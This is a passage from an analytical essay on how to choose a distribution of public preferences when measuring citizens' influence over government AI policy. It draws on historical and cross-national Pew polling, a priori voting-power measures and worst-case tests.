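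A distribution built from these surveys would show large swings in preferences even though the public never changed its mind. The inferred causation would also be backwards, because policy moved the survey answers. Real opinion often behaves this way. Coggins and colleagues studied 21 long opinion series on issues that regularly divide the US parties, and in 20 of them opinion tended to move away from the position of the president's party.

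Opinion on equal rights for black people, women and gay people, by contrast, became more liberal by about four to seven points a decade, whichever party held the presidency. Coggins and colleagues treat these trends as real changes of mind. If they are right, an analyst who routinely removes trends will discard the clearest examples of people wanting something new and keep the swings that may only be reactions to policy.

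It seems better to keep the trend in public opinion when setting the width of the distribution, and to account for it separately when estimating how policy responds. Otherwise, the policy effects of anything else that rose over the same years, such as the capability of AI systems, could be mistaken for effects of public opinion.

Pew's question asks about "increased use" of AI, so people may also be answering relative to how much AI is already in use. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), about half of US adults were using chatbots in February 2026, substantially more than in the summer of 2024. Concern barely changed in that time. People may therefore have come to accept more AI, in which case the near-zero variation in concern since 2023 hides a real change in preferences.

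### A narrow past

Most poll series on public policy contain few large changes in opinion. In *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, Page and Shapiro (1988) collected 1,128 questions that US pollsters had asked more than once since 1935. Opinion on 58% of these questions never changed by as much as 6 percentage points, the smallest change Page and Shapiro counted as significant. They found 556 significant changes, of which 44% were smaller than 10 points. Only 13% were as large as 20 or 30 points, and these usually took many years.

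Barabas objects in *Reassessing Public Opinion Stability* that the 6-point threshold doesn't account for the true sample sizes of many surveys, and that smaller changes can be significant. A change of about 2.5 points between two surveys as precise as Pew's in 2026 would be significant. But correcting the threshold would mostly add small changes to the record, so large changes would make up an even smaller part of it.

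This matters if an institution grants small demands and refuses large ones. A government that followed every change of opinion up to 20 points, but never moved further, would have fully matched about 87% of the significant changes that Page and Shapiro found. On an issue where opinion had never moved by more than 20 points, this government would look perfectly responsive, as Rule A did under the historical distribution.

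If opinion varied little in the past, historical data can also make the public look less influential than it is. Page and Shapiro's earlier finding that policy agrees with opinion most often after large, lasting changes in opinion suggests that some governments behave more like Rule B, which ignored small changes and followed large ones. Slow responses have a similar effect. Caughey and Warshaw found that large shifts in state policy resulted from many small steps over many years. Suppose that each year a government closes 10% of the gap between its policy and what the public wants. After a lasting change of opinion, it will have made 10% of the change in one year and 65% in ten. An analyst who compared annual changes in opinion with policy a year later would miss most of the response.

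Defenders of historical distributions could estimate the spread of opinion changes from hundreds of issues rather than from one alone, and so give changes of 20 points or more the probability that Page and Shapiro's data suggest. This improves on using five changes from a single Pew series, but it assumes that opinion about AI will behave like opinion about taxes or defence. Coggins and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this, since opinion on issues that regularly divide the parties behaved very differently from opinion on equal rights.

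Another reply is that a narrow distribution is correct if large changes are rare. On this view, an index should mostly reflect the demands people make, and a limit they seldom reach restricts them little. This position is coherent, but an analyst who holds it should describe the result as influence over ordinary changes of opinion. Otherwise, a reader worried about AI would take a slope of 1 as reassurance that the public could also obtain a ban.

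### A stable consensus

When opinion barely moves, the historical method gives almost no information about influence. If it doesn't move at all, Cov(X, Y) and Var(X) are both zero and the response slope is undefined. If it moves a little, the slope exists but is very hard to estimate. In a simple regression its standard error is the standard deviation of the other factors divided by the square root of the sum of squared deviations of X from its mean. With the other factors again at 5 points, the standard error is

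All six surveys: 5/√255 = 0.31

Surveys since 2023: 5/√2.75 = 3.0

In the second case, a true slope of 1 could easily produce an estimate of −2 or 4. Sampling error makes the estimate worse because it adds variation in X that the government has no reason to respond to. Sampling error accounts for about 92% of the variance in X since 2023, so an analyst who ignored it would get an average estimate of about 0.08 when the true slope was 1. She might conclude that the public had almost no influence, even though the government was following it exactly.

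Using all six surveys helps, but nearly all of the information comes from a single rise in concern between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. If officials tightened the rules because of what they themselves saw ChatGPT do, the regression would wrongly attribute the decision to public concern.

In such a case, a careful defender would report the slope as unknown rather than low. She could also look for variation within the public. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that the national figure has been flat since 2023 while age groups have moved in opposite directions. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. She could then check whether policy moved towards either group. But this would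 measure one age group's influence relative to another's, and the public as a whole could have no influence even if politicians listened to the old more than the young.

### Records from before AI took part

The studies of responsiveness described above end in 1979 and 2014, when people made nearly all the decisions. If the Department for Work and Pensions lets a model select claims for review, its past reactions to public concern may no longer be a good guide to the function f, because staff selected the claims then. Kulveit and colleagues think states respond to citizens partly because they need their labour, so f could also change across government if AI replaces that labour. Twentieth-century data could then give a high slope even after people had lost influence.

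Gelman and colleagues accept a similar limit on their own method. They think empirical data are appropriate for building and evaluating a general model if the data cover the areas where others will apply the model. Their election data met that condition because they came from the voting systems under discussion or closely related ones. Opinion and policy data from before AI took over a decision don't meet it.

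The defenders' best reply is that old surveys can still show how widely opinion varies, even if past responses to opinion are no longer a guide to current ones. The analyst can then keep the historical distribution for X and estimate f from the current system. This works as long as people form opinions in much the same way as before. Page and Shapiro found that statements by experts and commentators in the media were associated with very large changes in US opinion. If AI systems come to write or select much of what people read, opinion could become more volatile or more uniform, and it is hard to predict whether the old spread would be too narrow or too wide.

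Estimating f for the current system also takes time. Pew's series has run for more than four and a half years and contains one clear change in national opinion. If governments respond as gradually as Caughey and Warshaw found, an analyst who started collecting data when a department adopted an AI system would need many years to see the full response to such a change. The department would probably have replaced the system by then, perhaps several times, so the estimate would describe a mixture of systems, most no longer in use.

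## Drawing preferences from variation between countries

In 2025 only 16% of South Koreans said that the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. Pew's lowest figure for the United States since 2021 is 37%. An analyst who used only the American data would assign almost no probability to a public as relaxed as South Korea's.

The best argument for a cross-national distribution is that it widens a narrow national record using only preferences that whole societies hold and live with. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, report answers to the same question from 25 countries. The share of people more concerned than excited about AI ranged from 16% in South Korea to 50% in the United States and Italy, a range of 34 points, compared with 15 points in the US series over time. In 15 of the 25 countries, that share was lower than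 in any of the US surveys.

The wider range of preferences across countries can reveal a limit on public influence that doesn't show up in one country's history. Suppose the US government sets the strictness score of its AI regulation equal to the level of public concern, but never below 37. Every US survey found concern at or above 37, so the response slope under the historical distribution is 1. Under a distribution that gives equal weight to each of the 25 countries, some of which have concern below 37, the slope is 0.42.

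Recent changes also suggest that opinion within a country can quickly shift by as much as countries differ from one another. According to Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026), concern rose by 9 points in Sweden between 2025 and 2026. That moved Sweden from 31% to about 40%, roughly the British level in 2025. The change was largest among the young. Concern among Swedes under 35 rose from 24% in 2025 to 45% in 2026, according to Pew's *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026).

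For the United States, though, almost all of the extra range is towards less concern, because Americans were already among the most concerned publics in 2025. An analyst therefore learns little from this distribution about whether Americans could obtain much less AI than they have now. She could keep the spread between countries and centre it on the US figure, which would produce publics with up to 65% concerned. But no country in the survey had a public that concerned, so she would lose the method's main advantage.

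### Building the distribution

The analyst needs a question that pollsters have asked in the same form everywhere, a summary of each country's answers, and a weight for each country. If country i has an average preference xᵢ and a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, then

Mean = Σ wᵢxᵢ

Var(X) = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − Mean)²

The table applies these formulas to the 2025 figures. For the variance share, the regulation score again changes by one point for each point of concern, with the other factors at 5 points. The population weights use rounded national totals, such as 1,450 million for India and 340 million for the United States.

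| Weighting | Mean | Standard deviation | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries equal | 34.7 | 9.5 | 0.78 |
| By population | 29.4 | 11.4 | 0.84 |
| Countries equal, non-answers left out | 36.7 | 8.8 | 0.76 |
| By population, non-answers left out | 33.3 | 9.4 | 0.78 |
| Ten European countries, equal | 37.4 | 6.4 | 0.62 |

Weighting by population raises the variance share mainly because India receives 41% of the weight and has one of the lowest levels of concern, with only 19% of Indians more concerned than excited. But 26% of Indians gave no answer, and among those who did answer, the share more concerned than excited was 26%. Excluding people who gave no answer, in India and every other country, removes most of the effect of weighting by population.

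Equal weights seem more suitable when X is the preference of a whole public, since each country then provides one example of what a public has come to want. Oddly, though, a country that split in two would double its weight. Pooling all respondents without weights would be worse than either method. The United States would then receive 15% of the weight, compared with 4% under equal weights, only because Pew interviewed more people there.

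The choice of countries matters at least as much as their weights. A British analyst might reasonably restrict the comparison to Europe, which would lower the variance share to 0.62. Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) puts median concern at 40% in 18 high-income countries and 31% in 18 middle-income ones, so a list with more high-income countries will show more concern. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 survey included China, and adding it could change a population-weighted distribution considerably.

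### Variation inside countries

The analyst could use the whole distribution of individual answers instead of national averages. The law of total variance splits the variance of those answers into a part between countries and a part within them. If each person is scored 100 when more concerned than excited and 0 otherwise, and countries are weighted equally, the total variance in the 2025 data is 34.7 × 65.3, or about 2,265. The variance between countries is 91, or 4% of the total, and the other 96% is within countries.

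Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, found the same ordering for more general preferences. Their Global Preference Survey measured patience, risk taking, altruism, trust and two kinds of reciprocity (returning favours and punishing unfairness) among 80,000 people in 76 countries. Preferences differed substantially between countries but even more within them. Some of the variation within countries is probably measurement error, because a few survey answers measure one person's preferences imprecisely. These errors largely cancel out in national averages.

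Using the individual variance for the preference of a whole public would be a mistake, because it treats the entire country as able to switch from no concern to universal concern as easily as one person changes an answer. In the example, it would raise the variance share to 0.99. Individual variance is suitable for measuring the influence of a single person.

Differences between groups within a country are more useful. In Greece, according to Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, 59% of people aged 50 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 18% of those under 35. This 41-point gap is wider than the range between countries. An analyst could ask what the Greek government would do if all Greeks felt as older or younger Greeks do now. This is easier to interpret than supposing that Greeks held South Korean opinions, because both age groups live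 under Greek institutions. However, older people may hold their view partly because of their age, in which case a whole society could not come to share it.

### Do the answers mean the same thing?

The spread between countries measures differences in preferences only if people in each country understand the question in the same way. Falk and colleagues took unusual care over this. Gallup, which ran the interviews, translated every question into the local language and back, and tested the questions in 22 countries beforehand. For questions about money, the researchers scaled the amounts to each country's median household income. They also chose questions that predicted how people behaved in experiments with real stakes. Those experiments took place in Germany, so they can't show that an answer predicts the same behaviour in Kenya. Reassuringly, the survey measures were correlated with saving,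 donating and similar behaviour in almost all the countries.

Surveys about AI give more reason for doubt. Pew's 2026 survey found more people mainly excited than mainly concerned in only one of 37 countries, Israel. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in a Gallup survey of 37 countries the same year, positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34. Differences in which countries were surveyed may explain some of this contrast, but differences in wording probably explain more. Pew lets people say they are equally concerned and excited, and a median of 41% did. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found excitement and nervousness almost level worldwide, often in the same people, so a single scale from excited to concerned may describe their feelings poorly.

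Changing the survey question can also change which countries lie at the extremes. Brazil was among the most worried countries in the 2025 Pew survey, with 48% more concerned than excited about AI and 10% more excited than concerned. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a poll by the research firm Public First in which Brazil was among the four most positive of 15 countries about whether AI would make society better. Pew found that in 2026 at most 18% of South Koreans were mainly concerned about AI, yet around seven in ten or more expected it to reduce the number of jobs. An analyst who used expected job losses to measure the wish for less AI would move South Korea from one end of the distribution to the other.

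Some of the variation between countries may also come from how people were interviewed. In 2025 Pew interviewed people face to face in ten countries and by telephone in thirteen, while nearly all the American respondents and the Australian panel answered online. Average concern was 30.5% in the face-to-face countries, 35.6% in the telephone countries and 49.5% in the United States and Australia. Differences between these three groups make up 27% of the variance between countries. They may reflect real differences of opinion, since the face-to-face countries are mostly poorer, but people may also express less worry to an interviewer than they do online, and the survey data can't separate these explanations.

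Low concern may also come from unfamiliarity. In Kenya, 49% of people had heard nothing at all about AI, compared with 5% in the United States. If we suppose that Americans felt as Kenyans do, we may also be supposing that about half of them had heard nothing about AI.

### Countries that share their history

The 25 national figures are not independent draws. Becker, Enke and Falk found in *Ancient Origins of the Global Variation in Economic Preferences* that two populations' economic preferences differ more the longer ago their ancestors separated. Neighbouring countries also share languages, media and laws. The standard error of the figures' standard deviation would be about 1.4 points if they were independent draws from a normal distribution, but about 2.5 points if they held only as much information as eight such draws.

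Shared events cause a bias as well as uncertainty. Write each country's preference as

Xᵢ = G + Cᵢ

where G is common to all countries and Cᵢ is particular to one. When the analyst compares countries in the same year, G cancels out, so the spread she finds reflects only Cᵢ. A new AI system that alarmed people everywhere would change every Xᵢ and leave the spread untouched. The historical distribution does include such events, so the cross-national distribution is not always the wider of the two in the respect that matters.

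Preferences that no country holds receive no weight. In 2025, 50% of people were concerned in the most concerned countries, so a public with 80% concerned would receive none. Fitting a normal curve to the data would barely change this, since the curve puts the probability of 80% or more at about one in a million. That estimate would be unreliable if AI eliminated many jobs at once. In 34 of the 37 countries in Pew's 2026 survey, people already tended to expect fewer jobs, but no public has yet formed an opinion after experiencing losses on that scale.

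### Preferences that depend on institutions

People form opinions about AI partly in response to the institutions around them. In 2025, 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 22% of Greeks. Across the 24 countries where Pew asked the same people both questions, trust in the country's own regulation and concern about AI correlate at about −0.5. Low concern in India may therefore depend on confidence in the Indian government. If so, an analyst who gives Greeks the Indian level of concern has to decide whether to give them similar confidence in their own government. Doing so changes more than the preference, but leaving their confidence unchanged assumes a combination of low concern and low trust that may exist in neither country.

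Some evidence indicates that such differences are deep. Becker, Borner and colleagues, in *The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences*, review research showing that people acquire attitudes to risk and delay partly through their culture, which suggests that one society could not quickly adopt another's. Opinion about AI seems more flexible, judging by Sweden. An analyst can suppose an unlikely preference without contradiction, and whether a counterfactual preference must be one this society could realistically reach depends on what influence means. But if she used foreign data because they show what people here could come to want, the dependence of preferences on institutions weakens that reason.

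### Borrowing preferences and borrowing responses

Suppose an analyst wants to know what the UK's Department for Work and Pensions would do if the British were as relaxed about AI as South Koreans. She can take the South Korean preference and ask how the British department would respond to it, or she can look at how much AI South Korean agencies use and treat that as the answer. The second approach borrows South Korea's response rather than only its preference, which requires much stronger assumptions.

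Borrowing preferences means averaging f_UK(xᵢ, z) over the preferences xᵢ found in other countries. The function f_UK still describes British institutions, and the foreign surveys contain no information about it. Borrowing responses means replacing f_UK(xᵢ, z) with country i's actual outcome, Yᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ, zᵢ), as a regression of outcomes on preferences across countries does. To interpret the regression's slope as the UK's, the analyst has to assume that the same function holds in every country and that the other factors zᵢ are unrelated to the preferences.

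If the second assumption fails, the slope can be badly wrong. Let each government deliver a fraction b of any change its public wants, and let the other factors differ by c points, on average, for each point of difference in preference between countries:

Yᵢ = bXᵢ + Zᵢ, where Zᵢ = cXᵢ + noise

Then Cov(X, Y) = (b + c)Var(X), so the slope across countries is b + c. Suppose that a legal tradition of caution produces both worried publics and strict rules, with b = 0.2 and c = 0.6. The regression gives 0.8, although each public gets only a fifth of any change it wants. Now suppose that weak regulation worries people, as the figures for Greece would allow, with b = 1 and c = −1. The regression gives 0, although each government makes the full change its public wants.

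Pew's data include a pattern between countries that differs from the pattern within one of them. In Germany in 2026, 26% of people who had heard a lot about AI were concerned about it, compared with 41% of those who had heard little or nothing. Yet people in high-income countries, where more people have heard a lot about AI, were more concerned than people in middle-income countries. Someone who used the comparison between countries to predict whether hearing more about AI would make Germans more or less concerned could get the answer wrong.

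A better way to use foreign responses is to compare changes. Pew asked its question in 24 countries besides the United States in both 2025 and 2026, so an analyst can check whether rules on AI later tightened more where concern rose more. Permanent differences between countries, such as legal traditions, then drop out:

ΔYᵢ = bΔXᵢ + ΔZᵢ

This still requires that nothing else changed the rules in the same places at the same time. It also requires governments that can act separately. But four of the five countries where Pew found a rise in concern (Sweden, Poland, the Netherlands and Hungary) belong to the European Union and share much of their AI law. Even a sound estimate would be an average over governments. If half of them followed their publics completely and half ignored them, b would be about 0.5, which would be wrong for the United Kingdom whichever half it belonged to.

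## Giving every possible preference equal weight

A uniform distribution gives the same weight to every preference in a stated range or list, whether or not anyone has held it, whereas historical and cross-national distributions are based on the opinions of real publics. Voting theorists have defended equal weighting most fully, because they often want to judge rules that will outlast the current voters.

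### Behind a veil of ignorance

In 1958 the Council of Ministers of what later became the European Union had six members. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote could have changed the result only if the others had cast exactly 11 votes in favour. Their votes came in twos and fours and could never add up to 11, so Luxembourg had no power.

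Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, use this Council to show how to measure power. Six members who vote yes or no can divide in 2⁶ = 64 ways, and each division gets a probability of 1/64. Let r be the share of divisions in which a member is on the winning side. It is 42/64 for France, 38/64 for Belgium and 32/64 for Luxembourg, which wins half the time by luck. The Penrose measure, from which the Banzhaf index derives, removes the luck:

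ψ = 2r − 1

This gives 5/16 for France, 3/16 for Belgium and 0 for Luxembourg. Each figure is also the probability that the member could reverse the result by changing its vote. Suppose an outsider who knows the voting rule but nothing about the members will gain £1 million if a proposal passes and lose £1 million if it fails. Controlling Belgium's vote would be worth £187,500 to the outsider, and controlling Luxembourg's would be worth nothing.

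The outsider's ignorance is deliberate, because Felsenthal and Machover want to isolate the power that comes from the rules alone, which they call a priori voting power. They reason behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides the members' interests, alliances and diplomatic skill, as well as the issues they will vote on. Someone who designs a constitution is in a similar position, because governments and issues will change many times while the rules stay in force. When the Union gave France and Italy equal votes, it gave them equal a priori power, which Felsenthal and Machover compare to equality before the law, but it couldn't make them equally influential in practice.

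A fixed distribution also makes it easier to track influence over time. In the earlier example of a department that gave the public every change it wanted, the variance share fell from 0.8 to 0.2 only because opinion became more stable. Under a uniform distribution from −1 to 1, Var(X) is 1/3 every year, so the share stays at 0.97 as long as the department and the other factors behave the same way. If the share falls after an agency adopts an AI system, the analyst at least knows that a change in public opinion didn't cause the fall.

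### The light switch and its user

A second argument for equal weights comes from the design of experiments. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, consider a light switch. If an analyst takes the probabilities of "on" and "off" from how people use the switch, its measured power over the bulb will depend on their habits. One measure Comolatti and Hoel review is the covariance between cause and effect, which equals p(1 − p) for a switch that always works and is on with probability p. That is 0.25 if the switch is on half the time but 0.0099 if it is on 99% of the time, although the wiring is identical. Equal weights give 0.25 however people use the switch. Similarly, they prevent a measure of the public's power from depending on how often the public changes its mind.

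Comolatti and Hoel add that equal weighting amounts to randomising the cause, which breaks its links with any common causes. Random assignment with unequal probabilities, including those from the historical record, would also break those links. Some indices also don't need equal weights to keep habits from affecting the result. For the switch, the covariance and Var(X) are both p(1 − p), so dividing the covariance by Var(X) gives a response slope of 1 for any p between 0 and 1.

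In a real experiment, equal weights make the estimate more precise. With 100 trials split evenly between on and off, the standard error of the estimated effect is 0.2 times the standard deviation of the noise. With 99 trials on and one off, it is about five times as large. This is a good reason to use equal weights when an analyst can run the trials herself, for instance by giving an AI system invented instructions and recording what it does. It is less relevant to a government, because nobody can randomly assign public opinion.

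### Equal weight on votes or on vote shares

Giving every possible preference equal weight follows the principle of insufficient reason, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. The economist Max Albert objected that the principle doesn't determine which possibilities to treat as equally likely. With 20 voters, one could give equal weight to each of the 2²⁰ ways they could divide between yes and no, or to each of the 21 possible totals of yes votes.

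| Event | Equal weight on divisions | Equal weight on totals |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 vote yes | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 21 |
| Exactly 10 vote yes | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| The 20th votes yes, if the first 19 did | 0.50 | 0.95 |

Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *The voting power approach*, reply that the choice is clear. An even split can happen in 184,756 ways and a unanimous yes in only one, so they think it would be irrational to bet on both at the same odds. They consider the principle safe for a finite number of distinct, indivisible events, and they count the divisions as such events.

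The last row of the table gives a reason to doubt this. Someone who gives every division equal weight, and then sees 19 people vote yes, must still think the 20th is equally likely to vote yes or no. That would make sense only if she were certain that the voters had nothing in common, and a person behind a veil of ignorance couldn't know that. Felsenthal and Machover mean to disregard any affinity between voters, but by giving every division equal weight they assume there is none.

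The same choice separates two standard measures of power. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, explains that if each voter has her own probability of voting yes, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, her chance of being decisive is the Penrose measure. If all voters share a single probability, drawn uniformly from the same range, her chance of being decisive is the Shapley–Shubik index. Felsenthal and Machover think the Shapley–Shubik index measures a voter's expected share of the spoils rather than her influence, but an analyst can still use its probability distribution over votes to measure influence.

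In a large electorate, the two assumptions give very different results. If each vote is a coin flip, the share of yes votes among n voters has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, which is 0.0005 for a million voters. If every share between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the standard deviation is 1/√12, or 0.289. With a million voters, one voter's chance of deciding the result is about 0.0008 under the first assumption and 0.000001 under the second.

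Suppose a government would ban AI from benefit decisions if at least 60% of a million citizens wanted a ban. If every division of opinion has equal weight, 60% is 200 standard deviations above the mean, so the analyst would in effect test only near-ties and conclude that opinion made no difference to the policy. If every share has equal weight, the ban would happen 40% of the time, and opinion would explain all the variation in policy. Equal weight on shares is more useful for measuring the influence of a whole public.

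The choice of distribution also affects what counts as a fair constitution. Modelling votes as coin flips led some theorists to recommend the square-root rule for countries' votes. Napel describes a different model, in which each country's delegate adopts the position of its median voter on a scale of policies. In that model, if citizens of the same country tend to want similar things, giving all citizens equal influence requires giving delegates power in direct proportion to their countries' populations.

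### Scale, range and the list of options

Felsenthal and Machover concede a problem with applying the principle of insufficient reason to vote shares or any other continuous quantity. If X has a uniform distribution, then √X does not, and the principle gives no reason to treat X rather than √X as uniform.

The same preference can have two natural descriptions. Suppose that each benefit claim goes through two steps, and that software independently handles each step with probability s. The share of claims that software handles from start to finish is then X = s². The public's preference could be described by X or by s, which is √X. If X is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that the public wants software to handle more than 81% of claims from start to finish is 0.19. If s is uniform instead, the probability is 0.10, because the same preference requires s to be above 0.9.

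The choice of which variable is uniform also changes the influence index. Suppose the department follows the public until software handles half of all claims and then stops, so that Y is the smaller of X and 0.5. The response slope is 0.50 if X is uniform and 0.62 if s is uniform, even though the department and the set of possible preferences are the same in both calculations.

The range matters even more. Under Rule A, which limited any change to 0.2, the slope was 0.30 for a uniform distribution over ±1 and would be 0.15 over ±2. A percentage of decisions has natural limits at 0 and 100, but a budget or a prison sentence has no natural maximum, so the analyst has to invent one.

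The index depends on how finely the analyst divides the options when they form a list of separate items. Suppose she lists two alternatives to the present policy, "less AI" and "more AI", and the government would grant only the second, which is half of the listed preferences. If she splits "more AI" into software that selects claims, software that drafts decisions and software that makes them, and the government would grant all three, the figure rises to three-quarters. Splitting only "less AI" into three would instead lower it to one-quarter.

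Comolatti and Hoel show that equal weights can mislead when the list of possibilities is too long. In their example, a friend forgets to water a plant, and it dies. If the analyst gives equal weight to everyone who might have watered it, the Queen of England counts as much as the friend, and the friend no longer appears necessary to the plant's survival. They conclude that equal weights work well where the modeller has already narrowed the possibilities to sensible ones, as with a set of logic gates. For public preferences, narrowing the list requires judging what people might plausibly want. Defenders of equal weights hoped to avoid that judgement, but they still make it when they decide which preferences get zero weight and which get an equal share.

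The analyst should at least list preferences separately from outcomes. Janzing (2021), in *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason*, describes a device in which a ball enters through one of three openings. The first opening leads to two exits, and the other two lead to the same single exit. Equal weight on the openings gives each a probability of 1/3. Equal weight on the four possible pairs of opening and exit gives the first opening 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, only because the first has more exits. Someone who weighted AI policy scenarios equally would make the same mistake, because demands that a government could meet in many ways would appear in more scenarios.

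### The impartial culture

Researchers in social choice, the study of how groups combine individual preferences, have argued about equal weights for decades. Their "impartial culture" assumption is that each voter independently picks a ranking of the candidates, with every ranking equally likely. Researchers have used this assumption mainly to estimate how often majority voting produces a cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

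*Map of Elections* (2024) defines two further versions of equality. Impartial anonymous culture gives equal weight to each set of totals, which record how many voters hold each ranking but not who they are. A third version also ignores the candidates' names. With three voters and three candidates, one can count every case:

| Equal weight on | Cases | Cases with a cycle | Probability of a cycle |
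|---|---|---|---|
| Each assignment of rankings to voters | 216 | 12 | 0.056 |
| Each set of totals | 56 | 2 | 0.036 |
| Each set of totals, ignoring candidates' names | 10 | 1 | 0.100 |

For very large electorates, the first two probabilities become 0.088 and 0.0625. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman proved in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles* (2003) that 0.088 is the highest value possible for three candidates, unless the population the voters are drawn from contains a cycle. In a very large sample, the majority between two candidates matches the population's majority unless the population is exactly tied on that pair, so cycles can arise by chance only if all three pairs are tied. Among populations with three ties, the impartial culture makes cycles most likely. They conjecture that the same holds for more than three candidates. The impartial culture doesn't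 maximize the probability for every fixed electorate size, because other populations can bring it close to one half.

The impartial culture, which many people took to be neutral, therefore turned out to be an extreme case. This affects measures of human influence because in a cycle no option has majority support against every other, so the public has no single preference X for a government to follow. An analyst who assumed the impartial culture would overstate how often cycles occur.

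Tsetlin and colleagues complained that textbooks still repeated conclusions drawn from the impartial culture, although most researchers knew it was unrealistic. Researchers still use it, but often alongside other assumptions. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) treats it as a baseline and compares the results with those from real elections and from models that place voters on an ideological scale. *What Voting Rules Actually Do* (2025) tests voting rules on eight families of distributions, from identical voters to the impartial culture. *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (2024), by Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, surveys the distributions and parameter values used in papers at three AI conferences, to make some hidden standards explicit.

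*Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (2025) uses a "Perturbed Culture", in which each voter adopts the same fixed ranking with probability θ and a random ranking otherwise, so θ = 0 is the impartial culture and θ = 1 is unanimity. With two candidates, a million voters and θ = 0.01, expected support for the favoured candidate is 50.5%, which is ten standard deviations from a tie. A single voter's chance of being decisive falls from 0.0008 at θ = 0 to less than one in a trillion trillion. An analyst could report her influence index for several values of θ to show whether it depends on giving every ranking exactly equal weight.

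### How far the a priori defence succeeds

Under the 1958 rule, only 14 of the Council's 64 possible divisions (22%) would have passed a proposal. In practice, the divisions aren't equally likely, because governments negotiate before they vote. Axel Moberg, who had practical experience of EU decision-making, pointed out that they amend proposals until most or all members agree. The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis also objected that a priori measures ignore how decisions are made.

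Felsenthal and Machover accept the facts but reject the criticism, because the main purpose of their measure is "not descriptive but prescriptive". Miller, in *A Priori Voting Power When One Vote Counts in Two Ways*, likewise says that random voting is the right assumption for this purpose "though certainly not for many others". This reply succeeds for questions about the rules themselves. Luxembourg's lack of power, for example, was a defect in the 1958 rule, and no evidence about diplomacy could have excused it.

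It doesn't cover everything that defenders do with the measure. Felsenthal and Machover also recommend it as the best available estimate of actual power in the long term, when nobody can foresee the issues or the alliances. In *The voting power approach* they predict that the enlarged EU Council would tend towards "immobilism" under the Treaty of Nice unless it lowered the number of votes needed to pass a proposal. These are claims about behaviour, so evidence about behaviour can count against them.

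Prescriptions also affect actual power. Miller calculates that, under the apportionment that followed the 2000 census, a California voter has about 3.5 times the a priori power of a Montana voter in presidential elections. But Gelman and colleagues, using election forecasts, found almost no advantage for voters in large states. A reformer who took electoral votes from California to equalise a priori power could leave Californians with less actual power than other Americans. Felsenthal and Machover say that their theory doesn't lay down principles of fairness, so the reformer would need a separate argument that a priori power is the kind that should be equal.

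A more serious limitation for AI is that a priori power depends only on the formal rules. In the state that Kulveit and colleagues imagine, citizens still vote but no longer affect the important decisions. Each citizen's a priori power would stay the same as long as the electoral law did. This problem comes from the choice of f, so an analyst can avoid it by keeping equal weights on preferences and using a function that describes how the government and its AI systems really respond. Some proposed metrics of human power over AI take this approach, averaging over every goal a person might have.

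Equal weights were so convincing for the Council because the law supplied the list of possibilities, allowing each of six members to vote only yes or no. No law lists what a public might want from AI, or specifies whether to count those preferences in claims, steps or votes. An analyst who gives every preference equal weight should therefore state her scale, range and list, and recalculate the index with at least one reasonable alternative to each.

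## Testing the preferences or distributions that make influence look worst

Rule B had a response slope of 0.99 under a uniform distribution, although a department that follows it ignores every change of 0.2 or less. Any average can hide a refusal if it gives little weight to the preferences that the department refuses. An analyst who worries about refusals can look for them directly instead.

She can search for the worst preference, meaning the one with the lowest response ratio. If S is the set of preferences she is willing to consider, the result is

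Minimum over x₁ in S of [f(x₁, z) − f(x₀, z)] / (x₁ − x₀)

Or she can search for the worst distribution, meaning the one that gives the lowest value of an index such as the slope or the variance share. If D is the set of distributions she permits, the result is

Minimum over p in D of Index(p)

Searching for a worst distribution is the reverse of computing channel capacity in information theory, which involves finding the distribution that makes the link between two variables strongest.

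The two searches can give different results. Over ±1, Rule A's lowest response ratio is 0.2, because a public that wants the largest possible change gets a fifth of it. But if preferences are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.9, the department always delivers 0.2, so the slope and the variance share are both zero. The ratio compares each preference with the present one, while the slope under this distribution compares large demands only with each other. If the distribution's mean is the present preference, the slope is a weighted average of response ratios and can't be lower than the lowest of them.

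### Control that survives a change of mind

The case for testing single preferences draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom. In *Symposium on Philip Pettit, On The People's Terms*, Pettit says that having a free choice means being able to select any of the options, whatever you or anyone else would prefer you to do. Suppose an official lets a claimant choose between a human reviewer and an AI reviewer only because he knows she prefers the AI, and he would overrule her if she asked for the human. Her choice isn't free, even though she gets what she wants. An average over the preferences she is likely to have would miss this, because she nearly always wants the AI. A worst-case test would find it by checking what happens when she wants the human.

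This definition concerns individual choice, but it extends naturally to a whole public. In *Democratic control*, Pettit (2013) holds that people control a state only if they have an "individualized, unconditioned and efficacious" influence that pushes it in a direction they find acceptable. A public that got its way only while it wanted more AI would lose its influence as soon as it stopped wanting more.

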